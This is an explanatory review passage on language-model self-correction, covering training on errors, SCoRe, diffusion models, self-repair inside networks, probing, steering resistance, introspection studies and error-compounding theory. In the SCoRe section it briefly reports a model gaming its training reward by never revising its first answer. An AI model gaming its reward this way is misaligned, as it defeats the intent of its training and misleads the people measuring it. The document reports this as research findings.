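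The second version gained less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly ten points and Gemma gained nothing. Wu and colleagues say this version failed to significantly improve performance, which is fair for multiplication but understates the Sudoku gains.

The trained models handled injected errors well, so the researchers then gave them partial solutions that ended in an error made by the version trained only on correct solutions. Qwen recognized 8% of these errors on Sudoku, down from 94% of injected errors, and Gemma recognized 20% on multiplication, down from 83%. Qwen's recognition fell less on multiplication, from 100% to 78%, but its correction rate there fell from 99% to 40%.

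Qwen's error recognition rate was 8%, so correction can hardly account for its gain of about ten points on Sudoku. Training on errors probably improved its first attempts, and may have done the same for Ye and colleagues' models.

The injected errors themselves were fairly realistic. For 95% to 99% of the natural multiplication errors checked, the program that made the injected errors produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. But the injected errors occurred in different places from the natural ones. The program placed them at random, mostly in steps the model could do correctly, where its own calculation would expose the error. At a step where the model itself goes wrong, its calculation would confirm the wrong result. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their results.

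It also fits the way the models repeated mistakes after flagging them. A model would write "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues say this happened almost every time a model recognized an error without correcting it, but they also report that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of its failures on multiplication. Given the rates above, Qwen then repeated the error in at most about 40% of the cases where it had recognized it. Either way, these models could flag an error without being able to compute a better answer.

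The paper also reports that the versions trained only on correct solutions could not correct errors. This is weak evidence about innate ability, because the paper counted a correction only if the model first wrote the exact phrase "Ah! I made a mistake", which those versions had never learned to write.

This failure is compatible with Ye and colleagues' success. They trained all the weights from scratch on a single kind of mistake that their models naturally made. Wu and colleagues did much less training, 10,000 steps with four examples each, and their models needed the correct calculation as well as the habit of trying again. *Step Back to Leap Forward*, a 2025 paper on "self-backtracking", also reports success with supervised training on a token for going back. Wu and colleagues argue, however, that its models mainly learned a search procedure for one number puzzle.

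### Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts

One way to avoid the mismatch between injected and natural errors is to train a model on its own current errors. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for prompted revision in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a method called SCoRe. An answer key determines the rewards during training, but the model gets no feedback from an answer key during testing.

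Rewarding correct second answers was not enough. The model learned to give its best answer the first time and then leave it alone, which earns just as much reward as correcting a mistake. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus

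b = α (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus rewards a repair, penalizes damage, and is zero if revision changes neither.

These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems, as percentages of all problems. Both supervised methods trained the model on its own output. One used successful revisions and answers that were right on both attempts, and the other used wrong answers paired with right ones.

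| Training | First answer | Second answer | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Supervised, successful revisions | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Supervised, paired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The paper's headline improvement of 15.6% is in percentage points. Revising lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe-trained model's by only 4.4, so the improvement mostly reflects how badly the original model did. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The share of wrong first answers that were corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

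The original model's large loss also depends on the prompt, which began "There might be an error in the solution above". With prompts from Self-Refine, the same model lost only 1.0 point, which would reduce SCoRe's advantage to 5.4 points.

The programming results are better evidence that SCoRe teaches a model to fix wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, revision raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy by 3.0 points before SCoRe training and by 12.2 points after it (the paper reports the improvement as 9.1). The share of tasks that went from wrong to right almost doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share that went from right to wrong fell only from 4.9% to 3.0%. But first answers became slightly less accurate, so the final score rose by 7.9 points, from 56.7% to 64.6%.

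Kumar and colleagues also compared self-correction with voting using the same number of samples, a control that many earlier studies lacked. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 first answers and 16 revisions raised it by 10.5 points.

The supervised methods failed for a reason similar to the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment. As training on paired answers continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first answers and worse at correcting its own. Training on the model's current errors is therefore important, though not sufficient. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only single answers raised the accuracy of the model's first answers to 61.8%, but revision lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

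SCoRe is evidence that training can improve self-correction, but it does not show that the ability was innate or that it was absent before training. Before SCoRe, Gemini had already learned from a vast amount of text and corrected some of its errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why reinforcement learning works where supervised training fails, but they did not train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

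### Is the Transformer special?

The experiments described so far used only Transformers, so their results cannot show whether the ability depends on that design. A direct test would train a Transformer and another kind of network of the same size on the same data, with the same amount of computation, and compare how well they recover from the same errors. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) trained Transformers with as few as three layers to correct themselves on logic problems. It does not settle the question because it tested only Transformers, and they received feedback from a verifier.

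A Transformer's attention can look up the exact wording of the question at any point, while a recurrent network reads text in order and keeps only a running summary of fixed size. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, is a modern variation on the recurrent design that learns what to keep and what to discard. If a model recovers from an error by referring back to the question, a recurrent network that has lost a detail of the question should recover less often than a Transformer.

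A literature search found no matched comparison of self-correction in Transformers and recurrent or state-space models. *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning* (2024) studies the related abilities of copying text and reasoning step by step. Such a comparison would be feasible, since *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) mentions a Mamba-based reasoning model, M1.

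The closest evidence comes from a much older paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether a language model's mistakes accumulate as it writes. The researchers trained a Transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of text: real articles, its own output, real articles with the words shuffled, and random words. It continued its own output about as well as real text. It wrote fairly good sentences even after shuffled text, and its output after random words still had some basic language structure. The researchers called this "self-recovery" and observed similar behavior in an LSTM, a recurrent network without attention.

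This suggests that Transformers are not the only models that can return to normal text after damaged text. But He and colleagues judged the LSTM only from sample texts, and a fluent continuation can repeat or add to a factual error. The Transformer also did not recover completely. On a standard measure of text quality, continuations of real text scored 6% to 10% higher than continuations of shuffled text, and the gap grew with the length of the shuffled passage.

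Some networks refine an answer internally by passing their intermediate results through the same layers again. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025) reports that a standard Transformer failed on very hard Sudoku and maze problems, while networks with such loops did better. The design clearly matters for these problems, but the looped networks refine their answers before writing anything, so the result does not show how well they would correct an error already in their text.

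Diffusion language models provide a sharper test of the claim that self-correction comes from the architecture. They usually use Transformers too, but they don't generate text from left to right. The most common kind is trained to fill in words hidden behind masks. To generate text, it starts with only masks and fills in a few at a time, and it cannot change a word after filling it in.

Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, changed only the kind of noise used in training. At each stage of the process, a token either keeps its original value or is replaced by noise. In ordinary masked diffusion, that noise is always a mask. They mixed in random words, so the visible words were not always correct. The resulting model could revise its finished text, for example by changing "France" to "Mexico" in "Mexico City is the largest city in France".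 Models trained with masks alone did not gain this ability. Repeated revision improved text quality by up to 55%, measured by how predictable the text was to another language model.

Von Rütte and colleagues say that their model corrects mistakes without explicit training to do so. Although it was not trained on its own mistakes, it learned to replace random wrong words with right ones, which is very close to the same task. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) also says that error correction "comes for free" when the noise consists of random words, and adds that standard masked diffusion gives the model no examples of revision. These results are strong evidence against the idea that the Transformer design alone produces self-correction, since changing the noise in training was enough to make the difference. They are less informative about left-to-right models, which can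 always write a correction later in the text.

Masked diffusion models can also learn to revise through additional training. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trained models both to fill in masks and to correct the words they had filled in. These models outperformed ordinary masked models that had twice the training budget, so the gain did not come just from more training. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left the original diffusion model unchanged and trained a small added network to find its errors. The added network worked better on GSM8K when trained on the model's own errors than on random ones, which agrees with the results of Wu and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues on left-to-right models.

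## Measurements inside the network

Experiments that change the training data show what a network can learn, but not how it recovers from errors internally. To study this, researchers disable parts of trained models and measure whether the remaining parts compensate. They also search the models' internal states for signs that an answer is wrong. If every Transformer compensated for damage and had internal states that reliably indicated errors, the claim that self-correction comes from the architecture would be much stronger.

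### How layers build up an answer

Researchers call the list of numbers that a Transformer carries at each position, often several thousand long, the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it. Attention consists of several heads, each with its own learned rule for where to look in the earlier text and what to copy. The other part of the layer, the MLP, is a small network of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. If zₗ is the list after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are what attention and the MLP add, then

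zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ.

After the last layer, the network rescales the list to a standard size and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher score has a higher probability of coming next.

Because the final list is a sum, a researcher can estimate how much any one component adds to a token's score, which is called the component's direct effect. Ablation also measures a component's importance. The researcher replaces the component's output, for example with its output on an unrelated prompt, and lets the later layers run as usual. The resulting change in the score includes both the change in the component's direct effect and the effects of any changes in later layers.

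### Compensation for damage

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less harm than losing its direct effect alone would, even though later components that rely on that layer could fail too. The paper tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. In its examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the model's top answer, which made up for part of the loss. The other attention layers hardly changed, but some MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less.

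The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. It was surprising because it appeared in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the rest learns to work without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They defined

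self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

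Some of this repair comes from the final rescaling step. If removing a head shrinks the final list by about 2%, the network scales what remains up by 2%. If the right token's score was 15, this alone adds 0.3, more than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. Rescaling also explains how a network can compensate for losing a head in its last layer, with no later heads or neurons to take over.

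### Repair or a standing opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "self-repair" usually results from opposition between components that already exists in the undamaged network. When one component is removed, it no longer counteracts the other. In their account, a component usually does not respond to the damage itself, although the term "self-repair" suggests that it does.

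Ahmad and colleagues had four post-trained models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the core's signal by degrees, using a setting λ, whereas earlier studies had deleted components, which gives only one measurement. At λ = 1 the core behaves normally, at 0 it carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 it takes the value it would have for the opposite statement.

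A backup component that switches on after damage should contribute nothing new until the signal has weakened enough, and then jump. The contributions of later components followed a nearly straight line instead:

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Take a component with own = 1 and γ = −3. In the undamaged model it contributes −2, so it works against the right verdict. When the core's signal disappears, its contribution rises to +1. A researcher who only compared these two states would see a gain of 3 and might conclude that the component had come to the rescue, although its slope never changed.

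Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which makes them "counterweights", and the other 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at settings in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable attention heads followed the same rule, all as counterweights. The base versions of the four larger models responded in the same way, so the opposition doesn't come from post-training.

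The evidence is good for this task, but the proportions may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output favored or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. Such components may be unusually likely to oppose each other. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures could be right, since the two studies measured different components on different text.

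Counterweights that always oppose a signal can still limit the harm from damage, so the compensation is real. But they also lowered the score of the right verdict in undamaged models that were judging the statements correctly. They oppose the signal whether it is right or wrong, so the compensation isn't a response to an error.

### Layers that partly reverse each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found opposition between neighboring layers during ordinary use. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Over about 100,000 tokens, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The similarity between two unrelated vectors of 4,096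 numbers would almost never be as far from zero as 0.1. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's reversal changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones. But a negative similarity shows only that a layer removes something the previous one added, not that what it removed was wrong. The reversals were most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, and the researchers suspect that the reversals help the network interpret tokens whose meaning depends on context.

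These results show that such a mechanism is not universal among Transformers. Patrawala and colleagues found the effect in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest that dropout may be the reason, because both exceptions include it, but with only two exceptions this is a guess.

Architecture alone doesn't produce the reversal between layers in the other five families either. OLMo 7B showed no consistent reversal after 5% of pre-training. The reversal appeared by 21%, after roughly half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened. So pre-training produces it in some Transformers and not in others. GPT-2 compensates for damage without the reversal, which means the two effects are separate.

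### Why compensation does not correct text

Successful compensation brings the network's output back toward what it would have been without the damage, even if that output would have been wrong. McGrath and colleagues' measure reflects this because it tracks the model's top-ranked token rather than the correct one.

A wrong sentence in the text also poses a different problem from a missing component. In the ice-cream problem, where the model's text says 20 servings instead of 15, every head and neuron may be working normally and calculating correctly from the wrong number, so there is no missing component for a later layer to replace.

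### Reading errors from the hidden states

An internal sign of an error would help a network correct its text. Researchers look for such a sign with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the hidden states. Ye and colleagues' small models had such a sign even when their training text contained no mistakes. There is similar evidence from ordinary language models.

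In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and Sachan gave the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B additions such as 652 + 185 and read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers, on a set of problems where the model got half the answers wrong. Probes that predicted directly whether the model would make a mistake were also more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

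A probe could do the addition itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the model. To check this, Sun and colleagues also probed for the two input numbers. Probes recovered the numbers' digits almost perfectly at an early layer, but could not predict the sum until much later layers. The probes therefore seem to depend on computation the model has already done. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model doesn't always use.

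Probes trained on bare sums also detected wrong steps in written reasoning, with about 85% accuracy on GSM8K problems that need only addition. The tests mainly covered this one small model and addition, though the researchers report consistent results for Microsoft's Phi-3 and for subtraction.

The researchers then used a probe to choose which steps the model should redo. The probe flagged 200 of 685 reasoning steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, the researchers inserted a remark that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo the calculation. With the best wording, the model fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. With a stronger remark, it fixed only 16 and made one correct step wrong.

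Even with an accurate outside detector and a prompt that pointed to the exact step, the model repeated an error or made a new one almost nine times out of ten. The wrong sum was still in the text when the model tried again, which may have made it more likely to repeat that sum.

These results show that a readable signal is not enough for correction. Researchers choose what a probe detects and train it on labelled examples, so its accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Here the signal was readable before the model wrote the first digit of the answer, but the model still wrote the wrong digit. To correct the error, later layers would have to use the signal to change the output, and the new output would have to be right.

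A network may fail to correct an error because it checks a result before it has finished computing the right one. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models compute arithmetic but fail to check it, finds that the connections involved in detecting errors are concentrated in the middle layers. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the correct answer became readable mainly in the later layers. The explanation is tentative because it assumes that both findings hold within a single model, and the two studies used different tasks and methods.

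### Recovery from damaged input

Models often answer correctly even when a prompt contains misspellings, missing words or irrelevant sentences. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models do this by training two small Transformers only on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then testing them on sequences with some numbers replaced. The models could still continue many of these sequences correctly. Five post-trained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also recovered from damaged questions, though less often as the damage increased.

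To trace the recovery, the researchers ran the model on a damaged input and replaced the hidden states at selected positions with those from the clean input. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, restoring a damaged position changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model writes its answer. Disabling all eight attention heads in a single layer made little difference on average, so no one layer's attention was essential to the recovery.

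This is some evidence that a Transformer can tolerate errors in its context without training on errors. The result resembles the 30% success rate of the grammar models trained only on valid strings. But a regular sequence repeats its pattern many times, so a model can continue it correctly from the intact numbers without identifying the wrong ones, let alone flagging them.

Garg and Beck also trained a probe on the hidden state after the first layer to predict whether the model would fail. Its mean AUC was 0.78, so it would give a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 78% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Flagging the 10% of inputs with the highest risk scores caught 2.6 times as many failures as flagging the same number at random.

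A score of 0.78 is useful for deciding which answers to double-check, but it isn't evidence that the model judges its own answer. After one layer, the network has done very little of the computation needed to answer, so the probe probably detects how difficult or how badly damaged the question is. All of the damage was in the prompt, so the experiment also does not test whether a model recovers from errors in its own writing.

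### Slips on an internal map

Researchers can observe errors inside a model that navigates a map without introducing them deliberately. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a GPT-2-style network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random routes through Manhattan. The model predicts the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. Beckmann and colleagues could decode from the hidden states which intersection the model represented as its current position. For 99.6% of intersections, the decoded position was correct at least 90% of the time.

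Sometimes a wrong intersection became the most active in the network. Most of these errors did no harm, because the network represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, so a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was usually legal at the right one too. The model could then recover its true position from its records of earlier positions. When the researchers erased the position information from all earlier steps, they could read the current intersection correctly only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Keeping the last six positions raised this to 91.7%.

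The researchers tested whether recovery depends on those records by letting the model use only its last three positions in 400 cases where it had recovered one step after a slip. It found the true intersection in 43.5% of these cases, compared with 74% of matched cases without a slip. The model therefore needs a longer history to recover from a slip than to track its position normally. Because the researchers chose only cases that had ended in recovery, these figures don't measure how often the model recovers from slips in general.

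The network makes these errors itself and corrects them without special training, but the corrected errors never appear in the text. The model recovers while its written turns are still legal, and the experiment does not show that it recovers after writing an illegal one. When a slip led to an intersection with different legal turns, the model could write an illegal turn, and nothing in its output indicated that anything was wrong. In a demanding test with distant destinations, 8.5% of routes contained an illegal turn.

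### Returning to the question while under steering

Internal disturbances can also cause errors that do appear in the text. For example, adding a steering vector to the hidden states can push a model off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five post-trained models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with instructions for standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability properly, apart from a stray reference to optics.

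Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of its steered responses and did better than its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did better in less than 1% of theirs. No model started again in the 7,892 responses without steering.

The researchers looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. They found 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether a response matched its question. They then set these features to zero while steering the model.

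| Llama 3.3 70B under steering | Started again | Started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random features removed | – | 4.2% |
| Prompt to stop if it goes off-topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the 26 features cut the number of restarts by 25%, while removing comparable random features did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 features therefore play some part in restarting, but three quarters of the restarts happened without them. About half of the 26 were more active when the response was on topic, so they aren't a clean "off-topic detector".

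The most informative control tests whether off-topic text triggers self-correction without steering. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings from responses in which the steered model had started again, and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had written them. The unsteered model started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching test with steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the response, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, even if the model can't sense that its hidden states have been altered. Steering only makes corrections rarer and less successful.

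After the restart, something besides on-topic context may help the model stay on the subject. When the model continued under steering without any on-topic text before it, its continuations scored an average of 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. The average rose to 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the model's corrected text, and to 54.5 after the corrected text itself. On-topic context thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from an internal mechanism, or words like "I apologize for the confusion" might simply keep the model on the subject better than the on-topic opening does.

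This is the closest any of these internal experiments comes to self-correction in text. The correction is rare and seems to start from the text. The researchers can't tell whether Llama 3.3 70B did better because of its size, design or training.

### Self-monitoring or general anomaly detection

Related experiments test whether models can report a disturbance to their internal states when nothing in the text reveals it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its neural network, and asks whether it detects one. In some trials, the experimenter injects a pattern that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the concept correctly. It did so immediately, so it could not have inferred the injection from its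 own off-topic writing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this apparent self-monitoring may only be sensitivity to anything unusual. For a report to count as introspection, they require that it depend on internal states rather than on clues in the prompt, and that the network represent something about its own states instead of merely reacting to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number grew too large would detect many injections without any such representation.

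The researchers added trials without injections in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could distinguish injections from normal trials, often reported these prompts as injections too. When the researchers let the models name the prompt as the cause, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' reports therefore reflected whether something was unusual better than what had caused it.

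Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue for a broader use of the word "introspection", in which detecting an anomaly can count if the anomaly is internal and causes the report. In their test, the text stays the same and the model has to say at which of ten positions the injection occurred, or that there was none. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, accuracy on injected trials was 54% for Qwen3 4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

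Two controls suggest that the models responded to more than general strangeness. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting it, and fell below chance when they injected random patterns of the same size. But the researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best. Llama also raised many false alarms. With the digit labels shuffled, it named a position in about 87% of the trials without an injection.

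Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two groups of attention heads. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. When they reset the gate heads to their undisturbed state, the model tended to output "none" even if the router heads still encoded the position.

The studies' results also differ on whether models can identify what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that also process images. The table gives each model's highest rates. For the two large models, these are averages over several injection strengths at the best layer.

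| Study and model | Reports an injection | Names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |

When Qwen3 235B named a specific wrong concept, the concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. Injection also made the model agree with some absurd suggestions. At one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often. Gemma's results are harder to explain by guessing, since it named the right concept most of the time when it reported an injection.

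A model may also detect a change internally without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signs that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected injections, but these signs weakened in the final layers and the model normally denied that anything had happened. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a possible explanation, in which some features promote a default answer of "no" and others must suppress them before the model can report a change. Tsui's "Wait" drew out corrections in text much as the document drew out reports of injections.

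For self-correction, whether anomaly detection responds to mistakes matters more than whether it counts as "introspection". An injected concept pushes the network into a state it would rarely reach by itself, but a model's own wrong steps usually do not. In earlier tests, models' stated confidence hardly fell at such steps. A detector of unusual states could therefore respond to steering and to many planted errors but miss errors the model makes confidently. None of these introspection experiments tested whether the same heads or features respond when a model makes its own mistake.

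## What theory says about accumulating and correcting errors

Experiments cover only the models tested, so showing that every language model must fail on long outputs, or that every Transformer can correct itself, requires a mathematical argument. Theorists have offered arguments in both directions, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about recovery from errors.

### The case for exponential failure

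Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued that models that write one token at a time are doomed. In seminar materials quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he gives each token a probability e of taking the answer "outside of the set of correct answers". If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

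P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 1%, the probability of making no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 100 tokens, and 0.004% over 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". A lower error rate only delays the decline. The probability halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1% (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*).

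Miranda identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

The probability that all n tokens are right is the product of each token's probability of being right given that all earlier tokens are right. If each of those probabilities is 99%, the product is 0.99ⁿ, however strongly errors cluster after the first one. The formula therefore depends less on errors being independent than on the error rate staying at 1% when all earlier tokens are right, and on a single error ruining the answer.

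The phrase "outside of the set of correct answers" also leaves open what counts as an error, and the argument works only if errors are both common and permanent. If any wrong token counts, a rate of 1% is plausible, but the errors are not necessarily permanent, because the model can still correct them and end with the right answer. If only tokens that rule out a correct answer count, errors are permanent by definition, but they should be rare, because a model can retract almost anything it has written.

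### Adding a chance of recovery

The simplest alternative, which Miranda also proposes, is a chain with two states. At each step, a model that is on track goes off track with probability e, and a model that is off track recovers with probability r. If p is the probability of being on track now, the probability after the next step is

p′ = (1 − e)p + r(1 − p).

Setting r to zero gives LeCun's formula. With any positive r, p settles at r/(e + r), the value where p′ = p. At 1% error and 10% recovery per step, that is 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, because the model stays on track for 100 steps on average and off track for 10. After 100 steps, only 37% of answers are still free of any error, as before. The rest of the 91% are answers that went wrong and recovered.

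This result depends on the model always having the same 10% chance of recovery, however long ago the error occurred and whatever the model has since built on it. The experiments with planted and natural errors give reasons to doubt that. Jeon and colleagues found that failed solutions seem to reach a point after which the model rarely recovers, and Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors make new ones more likely.

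Even a small share of permanent errors changes the long-run outcome. Suppose that one error in ten is permanent and the model can recover from the other nine as before. The chance of being on track is then:

| Step | No recovery | 10% recovery per step | 10% recovery, but one error in ten is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.9% | 83.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.9% | 36.6% |

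Recovery from nine errors in ten makes the decline about ten times slower, but the decline is still exponential.

An uncorrected early error can also make the final answer wrong even if every later step is correct. If a model copies 15 servings as 20 in its third step, it can do the remaining arithmetic perfectly and still get the wrong number of cartons. Judged step by step, the model is back on track at step four. The 91% figure therefore applies to final answers only if "on track" means that the model has also repaired the consequences of its earlier errors.

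*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the inability to erase text as the main structural weakness of these models, because an early error may spread through the rest of the reasoning. It proposes checkpoints at which the model can erase and rewrite segments it is uncertain about. Erasing would help if a wrong sentence makes the model likely to repeat the mistake, but a model can recover without it.

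In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), language models wrote somewhat worse text when they continued their own output instead of real text, but the loss was limited and did not grow as the preceding text got longer. This contradicts the idea that distortions keep building up. The study measured quality, diversity and consistency rather than the correctness of an answer, so it does not show that a model would still reach the right answer after an early mistake in a long calculation.

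### The same chain applied to repeated revision

The two-state chain also describes a model that reviews its answer again and again. Reitich notes that Liu and Meng built such a model from the rates at which revision corrects and introduces errors. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same equation for each individual question. If r is the repair rate and d the damage rate, accuracy moves toward

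r / (r + d),

wherever it starts. With a repair rate of 20% and a damage rate of 6%, the limit is 77%. A model that starts at 50% rises toward that level, and one that starts at 80% falls toward it. This agrees with the condition for a single revision, r/d > a/(1 − a), which holds exactly when the initial accuracy a is below r/(r + d).

The limit is less reliable for a whole benchmark than for one question, because some wrong answers are easier to repair than others. The easiest repairs tend to happen in the first round, so the repair rate among the remaining wrong answers should fall in later rounds. A developer who measures both rates once and extrapolates would then overestimate the gains from further revision.

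### Errors that matter more than others

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, challenge the assumption that every token is equally risky. They separate k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the remaining n − k, which grammar and nearby text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Fang and colleagues found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens would have 90 key tokens. If each has a 1% error rate and the other tokens are always right, the whole text is correct 40% of the time. LeCun's formula, which applies the same error rate to all 1,000 tokens, gives 0.004%.

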